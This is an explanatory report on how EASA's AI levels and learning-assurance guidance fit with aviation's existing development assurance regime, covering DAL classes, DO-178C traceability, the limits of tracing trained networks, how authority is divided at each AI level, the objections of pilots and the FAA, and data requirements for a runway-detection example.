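# EASA's AI levels and how they combine with aviation assurance requirements

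## How aviation sets assurance levels and why trained models do not fit the method

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates civil aviation safety in the European Union. It certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, approves the organisations that design them, drafts technical rules, and checks that national authorities apply those rules consistently. Its remit also covers air traffic management, aerodromes and drones. A manufacturer that wants to put a trained neural network in a cockpit, or a service provider that wants to give one to air traffic controllers, therefore has to satisfy EASA or a national authority working under the same European rules.

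Two gradings determine how much evidence developers must provide. The newer one sorts AI-based systems (systems with an AI model in at least one part) into AI levels, from 0 to 3B, by how the system and its user divide decisions, actions and oversight. The older one, which is not specific to AI, sets how rigorously developers must build a system based on the harm a malfunction could do. EASA built its AI guidance on this older grading, which regulators and industry had developed for equipment that engineers specify in advance, down to each line of code. Engineers do not specify trained models this way, and much of EASA's work on AI since 2020 has gone into filling that gap.

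### From the harm a failure could do to an assurance level

The safety assessment of an aircraft begins with a list of failure conditions, which are the effects of malfunctions on the aircraft and the people aboard, whatever part caused them. Examples include losing every airspeed display and, usually worse, showing a wrong airspeed with no warning. For large aeroplanes, the category that includes airliners, EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* gives five classes of severity and the frequency allowed for each. The letters in the last column below are development assurance levels (DALs) from ED-79, an industry guideline on developing aircraft and systems that American engineers know as ARP4754.

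| Class | Effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or crew workload | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
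| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

The one-in-a-billion figure has a simple derivation. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, which leaves a budget of one in ten million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Nobody can check a budget like that until engineers have analysed every system on the aeroplane, so the rule-makers assumed about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

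10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

EASA calls the assumption of a hundred arbitrary, and the result is best read as an order of magnitude. A manufacturer must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic condition.

This kind of arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break at random, because they have failure rates. Software has no such rate, since a mistake in a program is present from the first flight and causes harm whenever its triggering conditions occur. Flight testing cannot supply a figure either, because a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to log a billion hours. Developers used to catch design errors through exhaustive tests and direct inspection, and EASA still accepts that for simple equipment. In complex systems, though, engineers may be unable to determine all the states or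 run all the tests required.

The substitute is development assurance, which entered European airworthiness rules in 2003, according to EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a memorandum for manufacturers. Development assurance is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the failure condition, the more of this work the developer must do. Calling software level A means that its developers looked for mistakes with about as much effort as the severity of a failure warrants, which is a weaker claim than saying it fails only once in a billion hours.

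An assurance level applies first to a function and then to the items that carry it out. A function is an intended behaviour regardless of implementation, such as showing the pilots where the runway is, and its level is called the function development assurance level (FDAL). An item is a bounded set of hardware or software treated as a single unit, such as the image-processing program behind that display, and its level is called the item development assurance level (IDAL). The two levels can differ because EASA gives credit for architecture. If two independently developed items would both have to go wrong before the function failed catastrophically, ED-79 allows the manufacturer to develop both at level B, or one at A and the other at C, while the function stays at A. The required level also depends on the type of aircraft. For the new vertical take-off aircraft, EASA may accept level A, B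 or C for a function that contributes to a catastrophic condition, depending on the aircraft's certification category.

Ground systems for air traffic management and air navigation services have their own scales: software assurance levels (SWAL) from 1, the most rigorous, to 4, and assurance levels (AL) from 1 to 6. Here too, the severity of a failure's effects determines the rigour required.

### Tracing code to requirements

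Developers of airborne software usually satisfy a level by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA issued in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The standard sets objectives that developers must show they have met, with 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

The biggest increase in requirements is between levels D and C. At level D, the developer has to show, broadly, that the software does what its top-level requirements call for. From level C upwards, the developer also has to account for the program's internal workings. Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B, but both are expensive to meet, and someone other than the author has to check more of the work.

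Engineers account for the software's internal workings by tracing requirements to code. They develop system requirements into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them with no further information. They record the links between each layer and the next. Reviewers follow these links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that no requirement calls for, since such code may do something in flight that nobody intended or assessed.

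For example, a low-level requirement might be to sound the landing gear warning horn when the height is below 500 feet and the gear is not down. The code is one line, with two conditions joined by "and". Engineers derive the tests from the requirement, never from the code, and a tool records which parts of the code the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this for the horn: low with the gear up (horn), high with the gear up (silence), and low with the gear down (silence). If no test runs a line, the developer has to explain why. A test or a requirement may be missing, but if nobody can say what the line is for, the developer must remove it.

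By the end of this process, a reviewer has fairly strong evidence about the program. Every line traces to a plain-language requirement that explains why it is there, and to a test that an engineer wrote from that requirement.

### Where the links break

Suppose the task is to find the runway in images from a camera in the aeroplane's nose. The system requirement is easy to write. The software must mark the corners of the runway to within a set number of pixels, by day, from three nautical miles out. But no engineer can write a low-level requirement that defines a runway in terms of pixel values and still covers wet asphalt, long shadows, snow at the edges and a taxiway running alongside. This is why engineers use a neural network. They collect images on which people have marked the corners, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the marks closely enough.

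What comes out is a very large number of copies of one small calculation. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a constant b, and passes on the sum if it is positive:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The code for this is short and can be traced to requirements. A requirement can specify the formula, a line can implement it, and a test can confirm the sum. A single photograph will run almost every statement in the program. But a network with random weights would pass the same code reviews and reach the same coverage without finding any runways, because the program's ability to detect them comes entirely from the weights. If weight number 48,212 has the value 0.0173, that value can't be traced to a requirement, because nobody chose it. Changing it might have no effect or might make detection a little worse on wet runways at dusk, and nobody can tell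 which by reading the number.

DO-178C provides for data that a developer loads separately from the code, such as a table of engine settings, but treating weights this way does not help much. An engineer can check a table of settings entry by entry because somebody knows what each entry should be, which is not the case for weights.

Developers can still test a network against the top-level requirement, and this would expose the network with random weights. But the tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms. Many ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test them all, but a reader of the code can see where the program starts to treat inputs differently. One test can then cover similar inputs, so testing the horn at 400 feet also establishes how it behaves at 399. Reading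 a network's weights does not reveal such boundaries, so a test on one image does not establish how the network will treat similar ones.

Statistical testing is a partial solution. If a network makes no errors on n images drawn independently from the conditions it will meet in service, its error rate per image is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A million images processed without error would therefore support a bound of about three in a million. That is far above one in a billion, a figure that applies to failures per flight hour rather than errors per image. Even the three-in-a-million bound holds only if the images represent the conditions in service.

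Trained models are difficult for the older method because the link between the requirements and the program's behavior runs through the training data, where the method has nothing to check. The difficulty is not randomness in operation, since a model can give the same answer to the same image every time once engineers freeze its weights after training.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, contains much the same diagnosis. EASA keeps the requirements-based approach for the whole system but accepts that existing methods need significant changes for the design layers that rely on learning. It calls the extended method learning assurance. This method focuses on the learning process, its verification and the data, which must be correct, complete and representative. The applicant has to give confidence that the trained model performs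 adequately on new operational data (generalisation) and maintains its performance in all foreseeable conditions (robustness). In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained that the extended method is needed because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

For the runway detector, an assessor would therefore check whether the training images include wet runways at dusk, whether people marked the corners correctly, and how well the network performs on images the developers kept out of training, instead of asking why weight 48,212 has its value.

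The older method still applies to the software around the model. EASA defines an AI/ML constituent as a bounded set of hardware and software that includes the item containing the model, the software that prepares its inputs and the software that processes its outputs. A program that crops and scales the camera image before the network receives it is ordinary software, so its developer follows the ordinary standards. EASA had already combined the two approaches when a developer proposed to embed a neural network in a product. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, which is a requirement for a novel feature that the normal specifications do not adequately cover. It applied to small aeroplanes, and its list of advisory material included both DO-178C and the first issue of the AI guidance.

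EASA does not yet accept learning assurance as widely as the method it extends, saying that there is little operational experience with the guidance and that accepted methods for some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. For supervised learning (training on labelled examples like the marked runway images), EASA will initially accept only constituents that contain no item at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1 to 3. It also withholds the credit for architecture, so a manufacturer may not lower the level of an item inside an AI/ML constituent by pairing it with another. Under Issue 02, an airliner therefore cannot use a network whose errors alone could cause a hazardous condition.

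### EASA's AI documents and the four building blocks

EASA published its first AI Roadmap in February 2020. Issue 01 of its concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, followed in December 2021 and covered only systems that assist a person. In May 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* extended EASA's plan beyond machine learning to symbolic, statistical and hybrid techniques.

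Three later texts are current, but only Issue 02 (March 2024) is finished guidance. In NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment dated 10 November 2025, EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Proposed Issue 03, dated 3 June 2026, is a consultation draft that extends the guidance to further techniques and more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August 2026 and still described it as a proposed issue on its consultation page on 5 December.

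Issue 02 groups its objectives under four headings, which EASA calls building blocks. In the AI trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes and classifies the application and assesses its safety, information security and ethical aspects. AI assurance covers learning assurance, development explainability (the insight into the model that engineers, certifiers and investigators need), and recording data in operation. Human factors for AI covers the pilot's or controller's need for explanations in time to use them (operational explainability) and for a workable way to share tasks with the system. AI safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains when the applicant cannot open the "black box" far enough to fully meet the assurance and human factors objectives. Every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis. The depth of work required under the other three headings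 depends on the application's criticality and AI level.

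## Who decides, who acts and who can override at each AI level

A system's AI level depends on what it leaves its user to do, regardless of which trained model it contains. For example, a manufacturer could use the same runway detector, with identical weights, to draw an outline on a pilot's display or to guide an automatic landing. The two products would have different AI levels because the pilot's job would be quite different in each.

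### The seven levels

The levels are based on authority, which EASA defines in Issue 02 as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The two parties are the system and its end user, the pilot, controller or other person who works with it in operation. In the table, Levels 1A to 3B follow Issue 02, while Level 0 comes from later texts.

| AI level | Who decides | Who acts | Oversight that remains | Who is accountable |
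|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | People, with no link from the system's output to a decision | People; the system only gathers and analyses information | No end user deals with the system directly | As today, by implication |
| 1A: human augmentation | End user, with better information | End user | End user keeps full authority | As today |
| 1B: human assistance | End user, with options or advice from the system | End user | End user keeps full authority | As today |
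| 2A: human-AI cooperation | End user, or the system under the user's direction | System | Full authority: the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | End user |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Both; the system makes some decisions by itself | Both | Partial authority: the user monitors the system and can intervene in every action | End user |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | System | System | Limited authority: after an alert, the user can override selected decisions and actions for safety or security | Unsettled |
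| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | System | System | No end user takes part in the operation | Unsettled |

In Issue 02, EASA takes the view that Levels 1 and 2 do not change today's accountability arrangements, but that giving a system authority at Level 3 will need specific thought. EASA was still treating accountability as an open question in September 2026, when it suggested that Asia-Pacific regulators ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

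### How an applicant finds the level

Under Issue 02, before classifying the system, the applicant lists the end users, with their roles and expected expertise, and the high-level tasks each will perform with the system. A high-level task, such as descending the aircraft, is a group of smaller tasks, described at the interface between the person and the system.

The applicant then decides where the system begins and ends. On an aircraft, a system is a set of related items that perform a function, while European air traffic rules also count procedures and people as part of a functional system. The applicant next writes a concept of operations, which sets out who does which task in which conditions, including when the system is not working as expected. A functional analysis breaks the functions down until it is clear which items contain a trained model.

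The applicant then compares what the system contributes to each high-level task with four stages of handling information, which EASA took from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues on how people interact with automation. Information acquisition is sensing and registering inputs, and information analysis is drawing inferences from them. Decision-making is choosing between alternatives, and action implementation is carrying out that choice.

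In the 2000 paper, each stage can have its own degree of automation, from low to high. A later research project, HARVIS, separated automation that supports a person at a given stage from automation that performs the stage by itself, and EASA built on that distinction. For a landing system based on the runway detector, the result would look like this:

| Stage | What the system does | AI level |
|---|---|---|
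| Information acquisition | Sharpens the camera image for the pilot | 1A |
| Information analysis | Marks the runway and predicts the touchdown point | 1A |
| Decision-making | Recommends landing or going around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) | 1B |
| Action implementation | Sets the flaps and landing gear once the pilot has decided to land | 2A |
| Decision and action | Continues the landing by itself at decision height, while the pilot watches and can still go around | 2A |

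The stages alone do not distinguish the levels above 2A from one another, because a system at any of them can both decide and act. EASA therefore also classifies automatic functions by the oversight the end user keeps. They are "directed" at 2A, "supervised" at 2B, "safeguarded" at 3A and "non-supervised" at 3B.

The applicant must classify only what the AI-based system contributes, leaving out tasks that the person performs alone and tasks that belong to equipment without machine learning. The applicant must also judge the high-level task rather than small internal functions. For example, the runway detector might discard blurred images without consulting anyone. The pilot was never meant to oversee that step, but an analyst who looked at it alone could wrongly classify it as non-supervised automation, level 3B.

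If several levels apply to one system, the highest applies, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. The level also doesn't change during operation. A system that can land the aeroplane in clear weather but only gives advice in fog is still a 2A system in fog. EASA contrasts this with ordinary automation scales, on which a system can move up and down between phases of a flight. An AI level instead determines which objectives the developer has to meet, and that work is finished before the aircraft takes off.

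### From advice to action: Level 1 to Level 2

At Level 1, the end user makes every decision. A 1A system improves the information the user sees by sorting it, combining it or predicting what comes next. A 1B system helps the user choose a course of action, even if there are only two options. EASA's example is a suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends.

Level 2 is the first level at which the system can select actions and carry them out. It also includes systems that only carry out the user's decisions, such as an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach when the pilot decides to.

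Issue 02 is inconsistent about who carries out actions at Level 1. EASA says in the overview that the end user carries out all of them. It then says in the classification guidance that a Level 1 system may carry out some actions automatically without this affecting its level, but shortly afterwards it places automatic execution of a user's decision at Level 2A.

One way to reconcile these passages is to look at which part of the system acts. An AI-based system includes conventional parts, so if the pilot accepts a suggested frequency and ordinary electronics tune the radio, the system can reasonably stay at 1B. If the system carries out a whole course of action, as in the approach example, it belongs at 2A. EASA does not state this distinction, and the rule about doubt would place borderline cases at 2A.

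### Cooperation and collaboration: Level 2A to Level 2B

In cooperation, the system helps the end user achieve the user's own goal, while in collaboration the two work towards a shared goal. This distinction is hard to apply on its own, because "land safely" could be the pilot's goal or a shared one, and nothing in the equipment would show which. EASA also provides more concrete tests.

EASA distinguishes the allocation scheme, which is the full range of tasks that could go to either the human or the AI system, from the allocation pattern, which is how those tasks are divided at a particular moment. For example, the scheme for a system that manages altitude might give it access only to the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude. The pattern could change during the flight, so that the system only adjusts speed to hold altitude in cruise but also handles flaps, thrust and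 attitude in the initial climb.

The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. At 2A, the designers also fix the pattern in advance, so the pilot knows before take-off which tasks the system will perform during the climb. At 2B, the pilot and the system can change the pattern in real time. During descent, for instance, the system might manage speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. Tasks can pass between them, but each task belongs to only one of them at a time.

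Rearranging tasks in flight requires communication, which is very important for collaboration but matters little for cooperation. It also requires what EASA calls "shared situation awareness". EASA says it uses this phrase for ease of reading and accepts that a machine has only a representation of the situation.

EASA describes the user's authority as full at 2A because the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B the user can still intervene in every action, but EASA describes their authority as partial because the system makes some decisions in relative independence and the definition no longer includes the ability to cross-check every decision. EASA's example of a 2B system is a virtual co-pilot that discusses changes of plan with the pilot in natural language, in an aircraft with a reduced crew.

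### Full authority: Level 2 to Level 3

The end user of any Level 2 system must be able to intervene at any time. At Level 3A, the user can override the system only where safety or security requires it, and does so in response to an alert. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alarm sounds. The operator does not follow each drone's decisions, and could not do so if the fleet were large enough.

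EASA describes the system as having full authority at Level 3 even though the 3A user keeps limited authority. These statements are consistent if "full" refers to normal operation, in which the system needs nobody's approval. After an alert, the user may take back partial or full authority, depending on the concept of operations. In Issue 02, Level 3B differs from 3A only in having no end user present. EASA left a more precise distinction between the two levels, and the oversight arrangements for both, to the work that became Proposed Issue 03.

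### Changes of name, and the arrival of Level 0

The names of the levels have changed more than their numbers. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes an earlier version of the scheme in which Level 3A was "overridable" and Level 3B "nonoverridable". Guillaume Soudain, then EASA's senior software expert, said every level would keep some human oversight, because people must oversee the design phase.

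"Human-AI teaming" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because its meaning varies between texts. In Issue 02 it covers all of Level 2, with cooperation and collaboration as its two forms. EASA's notice on NPA 2025-07, as reposted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, uses it the same way. When EASA announced Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, it called Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", and applied that name to Issue 02 as well. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, "human-AI teaming" is now a second name for 2B alone. An engineer therefore has to check which text a statement about human-AI teams comes from before deciding whether it covers a 2A system. Until EASA finalises the draft, the published guidance still uses the wider meaning.

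EASA added Level 0 between March 2024, when Issue 02 described three general levels, and June 2026, when Proposed Issue 03 had four. EASA has since attributed all four to its roadmap. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. Such systems had no obvious place in Issue 02, because even Level 1A concerns information that somebody sees. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the boundary between Levels 0 and 1 depends only on whether an end user deals with the system directly.

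### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose an air traffic controller accepts 99 out of every 100 suggestions from a tool that sequences arriving aircraft. The tool is at Level 1B because nothing happens until the controller accepts a suggestion. The acceptance rate does not affect the level, and it would be hard to use as a criterion because a high rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that the controller has stopped checking.

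The level can therefore understate how much an operation depends on a system. EASA knows this, and warned in its 2026 paper that people may over-trust a system's outputs and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It addresses the problem through human factors requirements and the safety assessment, without changing the level.

An override that the pilot cannot use in time causes more difficulty. If a system completes an evasive turn in two seconds, and the pilot needs three to notice the turn, judge it and press the disconnect button, the pilot cannot affect the turn. On any sensible reading, the pilot then lacks the ability to intervene that Level 2 requires.

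The system does not fit neatly at Level 3A either, because a 3A user must be able to override it when safety demands. Level 3B is also a poor fit, since it assumes that no user is involved and this pilot is in the cockpit. The rule about doubt would push the system out of Level 2, and so outside the scope of Issue 02. The manufacturer might reply that the turn is an internal function the pilot was never meant to oversee. EASA sets no time limit in the classification procedure, so the applicant and the authority would have to settle the point.

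Systems with functions at different levels are easier to classify, because the whole system takes the highest level. The landing system in the earlier table has functions at 1A, 1B and 2A, so it is at 2A. This gives manufacturers a reason to package the advisory functions as a separate system with a lower level, though whether they can depends on where they drew the system's boundary at the start.

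A conventional autoland has no AI level because it contains no trained model. Airliners have landed themselves for decades using control laws that engineers wrote by hand, with the pilots monitoring and ready to take over. This division of authority resembles 2A, and EASA uses an autoland as an example of 2A, but only for a system that contains a trained model. If a manufacturer added a network that drew the runway on the pilot's display while the conventional equipment flew the landing, the network would be at 1A. If the network's output guided the landing, the system would be at 2A.

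The AI level is thus a poor guide to how automated a cockpit is, because it ranks authority only among systems that contain AI. That limit makes sense if the aim is to address the missing link between requirements and behaviour, since the autoland's engineers can still trace its code. Proposed Issue 03 widens the scope to systems that draw inferences from a base of logic and knowledge. Programs with hand-written, traceable rules remain outside it, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.

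### The pilots' objection to shared authority

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots' associations, opposes giving AI systems any authority in safety-critical work, at least with present technology. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about NPA 2025-07, the ECA accepts that AI can support analysis and improve efficiency, but says humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority", with full oversight and ultimate responsibility. It also cautions against rules that could be read as granting a system even limited operational authority.

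The ECA's reasons mostly concern opacity. It considers systems unsuitable for such work if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision, and it wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else on board. It also points out that a system may stop giving answers at the edge of its operational design domain (the specific conditions for which engineers designed the AI/ML constituent), or may make up an answer without any warning to the user.

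Level 1 systems can meet the ECA's demand, while Level 2B and Level 3 systems cannot. For Level 2A, the answer depends on what "sole decision-making authority" means. A system that continues a landing by itself at decision height would be unacceptable if the phrase means that a machine may never make a decision, but acceptable if it means that the pilot can always override the machine.

EASA's comments in the same article make the disagreement fairly clear, although they don't answer the pilots directly. EASA sees authority as something to grade and restrict. It told Halldale that the proposed framework classifies systems by their authority and adjusts assurance requirements to the safety impact, so that low-risk applications can advance sooner and critical ones face stronger oversight. It also pointed to limits it has set, including an initial cap on criticality and a ban on safety-related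 systems that keep learning in service.

The ECA's argument is stronger against opaque models than against shared authority itself. A conventional autoland system already makes decisions without pilots approving each one, and pilots work with it because engineers can explain its behaviour and crews train for its failures. If opacity is the obstacle, better evidence about trained models could eventually remove it. The ECA seems to allow for this when it refers to the current maturity of the technology.

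EASA's position is weakest at Level 2B, where the pilot has only partial authority but remains accountable for the whole operation, including decisions the system made by itself. The pilot's power to intervene justifies this accountability only if the pilot can recognize a bad decision in time.

### The FAA's objection to treating AI as a person

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), EASA's American counterpart, objects to describing AI as a partner. One principle in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) is that people should regard AI as a piece of computing and never as a person. The FAA argues that personifying AI blurs responsibility. When automation takes over work that people used to do, responsibility moves from the operator to the system's designer, and calling AI a colleague suggests that the AI itself could carry some of it.

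The FAA is also worried about what pilots will expect. A pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may assume that it will fail as a colleague would, by getting tired or mishearing an instruction, but its malfunctions are nothing like that. Avinash Pinto of MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, made the same point at meetings with the FAA and industry. Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes him as saying that pilots must understand AI as a distinct system with its own modes and malfunctions, so that they don't misjudge it when something goes wrong.

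EASA's virtual co-pilot is nearly a direct example of what the FAA rejects. In the roadmap, the FAA says that AI cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, the methods a crew uses to share information and work. But it accepts that AI can perform autopilot functions and have some control authority over a flight. The two agencies therefore agree more on what a machine may do than their wording suggests.

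The FAA and EASA differ more on accountability. The FAA holds the designer and maintainer of the AI accountable unless the law places that responsibility elsewhere, and says responsibility shifts towards the designer as automation grows. EASA considers the present arrangements unaffected up to and including Level 2B. Both positions could hold for an ordinary flight, with the designer accountable for the equipment and the pilot for the operation. After an accident that began with a Level 2B system's own decision, the two agencies might hold different people accountable.

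EASA does not seem to have answered the FAA directly. Its best defence is that most of its definitions do not need the word "teaming", since engineers can specify and test who has which task, who may reassign it and who can intervene. The shared goal is harder to defend, because it is difficult to explain how a machine can share a goal without treating it as a person. EASA has since limited its use of "teaming" to Level 2B, though there is no evidence that it did so because of the FAA's warning.

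The FAA also wants regulators to treat problems between people and automation as human factors problems, and as AI problems only where AI adds risks that other automation lacks. It cites the ACAS X collision-avoidance standard, which uses risk models developed through machine learning, as an example of AI already being used in a familiar kind of equipment. Under this approach, a conventional autoland system and a machine-learned one with the same authority would raise mostly the same questions about the pilot's role, whereas EASA assigns an AI level only to the machine-learned one.

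The FAA called its roadmap a living document, but no later publication seems to have replaced the roadmap's position on personification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository on work done between 2021 and 2024, evaluates verification and validation methods. The FAA's own use of AI has attracted more attention. *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency used an AI platform to monitor a SpaceX Starship test flight and is considering AI for certification projects. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that, a month earlier, Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to review how the FAA had assessed that tool's risks. The 2024 roadmap concentrates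 on aircraft and excludes AI meant to use airspace more efficiently, while EASA's levels apply to controllers' tools as well as to cockpits.

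## Learning assurance and the evidence required of a trained model

Learning assurance is EASA's extended method for trained models. Issue 02 defines it as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The AI/ML constituent must then meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise, and stay robust.

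The wording is close to that of development assurance, but the phrase about performance is an important difference. If a conventional program violates a requirement, it has a bug, and its developer fixes it, but a network that misplaces the runway in one image out of a thousand may still meet its performance requirement if the safety assessment allowed for that error rate.

### The W-shaped process

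Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and on the right side engineers test each layer against the requirements at the same level on the left. EASA and Daedalean, a company developing autonomous flight systems, extended the V to a W in a 2020 joint report. The first half of the W runs from requirements through data to training, then up to verification of the trained model. The second half runs down through implementation, then up to verification of the finished constituent.

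The W-shaped process has two halves because the model exists in two forms. Developers train it on powerful computers, then convert it into a version that can run on board, which EASA calls the inference model. Results for the trained model do not automatically hold for the inference model.

| Step | Main objectives | Evidence for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and requirements | DA-01 to DA-09 | A learning assurance plan, numbered requirements, the operational design domain, quality requirements for the data |
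| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Labelled images, traceable to their source and split into three sets, with reports on their quality |
| Training | LM-01 to LM-07 | The network's architecture, the training settings and error curves, a bound on generalisation |
| Verification of the trained model | LM-08 to LM-15 | Errors on the test set, results on stability and robustness, a description of the final model |
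| Implementation | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | A record of each conversion, and ordinary software and hardware assurance |
| Verification of the inference model | IMP-06 to IMP-11 | The tests repeated with the converted model and on the target hardware |
| Checks on the data and the verification | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 | Confirmation that the tests covered the requirements and the design domain |
| Verification of the constituent's requirements | DA-10 | Test results from the fully integrated system |

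Parts without a trained model go through the usual V-shaped development process in parallel. Developers also repeat steps many times, since they may have to go back and collect more images after a poor test result.

EASA is relying on industry and research to complete its means of compliance. The main industry standard will be ED-324, which EUROCAE is writing with the American body SAE. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

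The main research effort was MLEAP, a two-year project with EU funding that ended in May 2024, two months after EASA published Issue 02. Its members were Airbus Protect, a risk management subsidiary of Airbus, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that makes software for checking neural networks. As Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, report, they tried methods on small practice problems first and then on three aviation tasks:

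- Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, including English with French and Chinese accents, with a target of 10 per cent of words wrong.
- Finding lightning strikes and dents in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95 per cent.
- Reproducing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, with a neural network.

### Defining the conditions the model must handle

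Under DA-02, the applicant writes down the safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements for the constituent. These include requirements to monitor whether the system is still in the conditions it was designed for and to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data.

The conditions themselves come in two layers. The operational domain (OD) describes where the whole system is meant to work. Under DA-03, the applicant refines it into an operational design domain (ODD) for the constituent, and traces each parameter back to the OD where there is a counterpart. For the runway detector, part of the result might look like this:

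| Parameter | OD of the landing system | ODD of the constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | Up to 3 nautical miles | Up to 3.5 nautical miles |
| Precipitation | None, rain, light snow | None, rain |
| Image blur from vibration | Not defined | Up to 3 pixels |

The ODD can be narrower than the OD, as it is for snow. The landing system may operate in light snow, but it has to detect the snow and stop relying on the network. In exceptional cases, an ODD range can be wider than the OD range, as it is for distance, if training on the extra images improves the model. The blur limit exists only in the ODD because it concerns the camera. Ranges can also depend on one another. For example, the permitted distance might shrink as visibility falls.

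The ODD serves some of the same purposes as low-level requirements in ordinary software. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA describes the OD and ODD in Proposed Issue 03 as a "proxy" for traceability. Even when engineers cannot trace an output to a particular rule, they can determine whether it arose in conditions that the developer had declared and tested.

This makes mistakes in the ODD serious, and EASA leaves much of the method to the applicant. Under DA-07, experts review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that developers have no further guidance on defining either domain. They propose a standard tabular language for defining them.

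Training may also reveal unforeseen requirements. The three-pixel blur limit, for example, might come from an experiment in which the network failed on blurrier images. Under DA-08 and DA-09, the applicant passes these derived requirements to the system's safety assessors, who need to know that the aircraft could lose its runway guidance in heavy vibration.

### Collecting, labelling and checking the data

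Under DA-04, the applicant sets data quality requirements before collecting any data. These requirements cover the data's origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling and protection from corruption. DM-01 to DM-05 then cover collection, labelling and preparation. Every operation on the data should be reproducible, so that an assessor can follow an image from the camera to the training set.

Labelling errors are particularly dangerous because developers measure the network against the labels. If the annotators place every runway corner four pixels too far to the left, the network will learn to do the same. It will score well on test images labelled with the same error.

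A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), and representative if those conditions appear in the same proportions as in operation.

One method in Issue 02 for measuring completeness is to divide each parameter's range into intervals and count the images in every combination of intervals. This works well for a few parameters. But ten parameters with five intervals each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations, and a million images could fill at most about a tenth of them. Checking two parameters at a time reduces the total to 1,125 combinations, 25 for each of the 45 pairs, but it can miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions are present together, such as a wet runway, a low sun and a crosswind.

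Another method, principal component analysis, reduces the data to two or three dimensions so that an engineer can look for gaps and clusters on a plot. The reduction may hide a gap, so an even plot is weaker evidence of good coverage than an uneven plot is of poor coverage.

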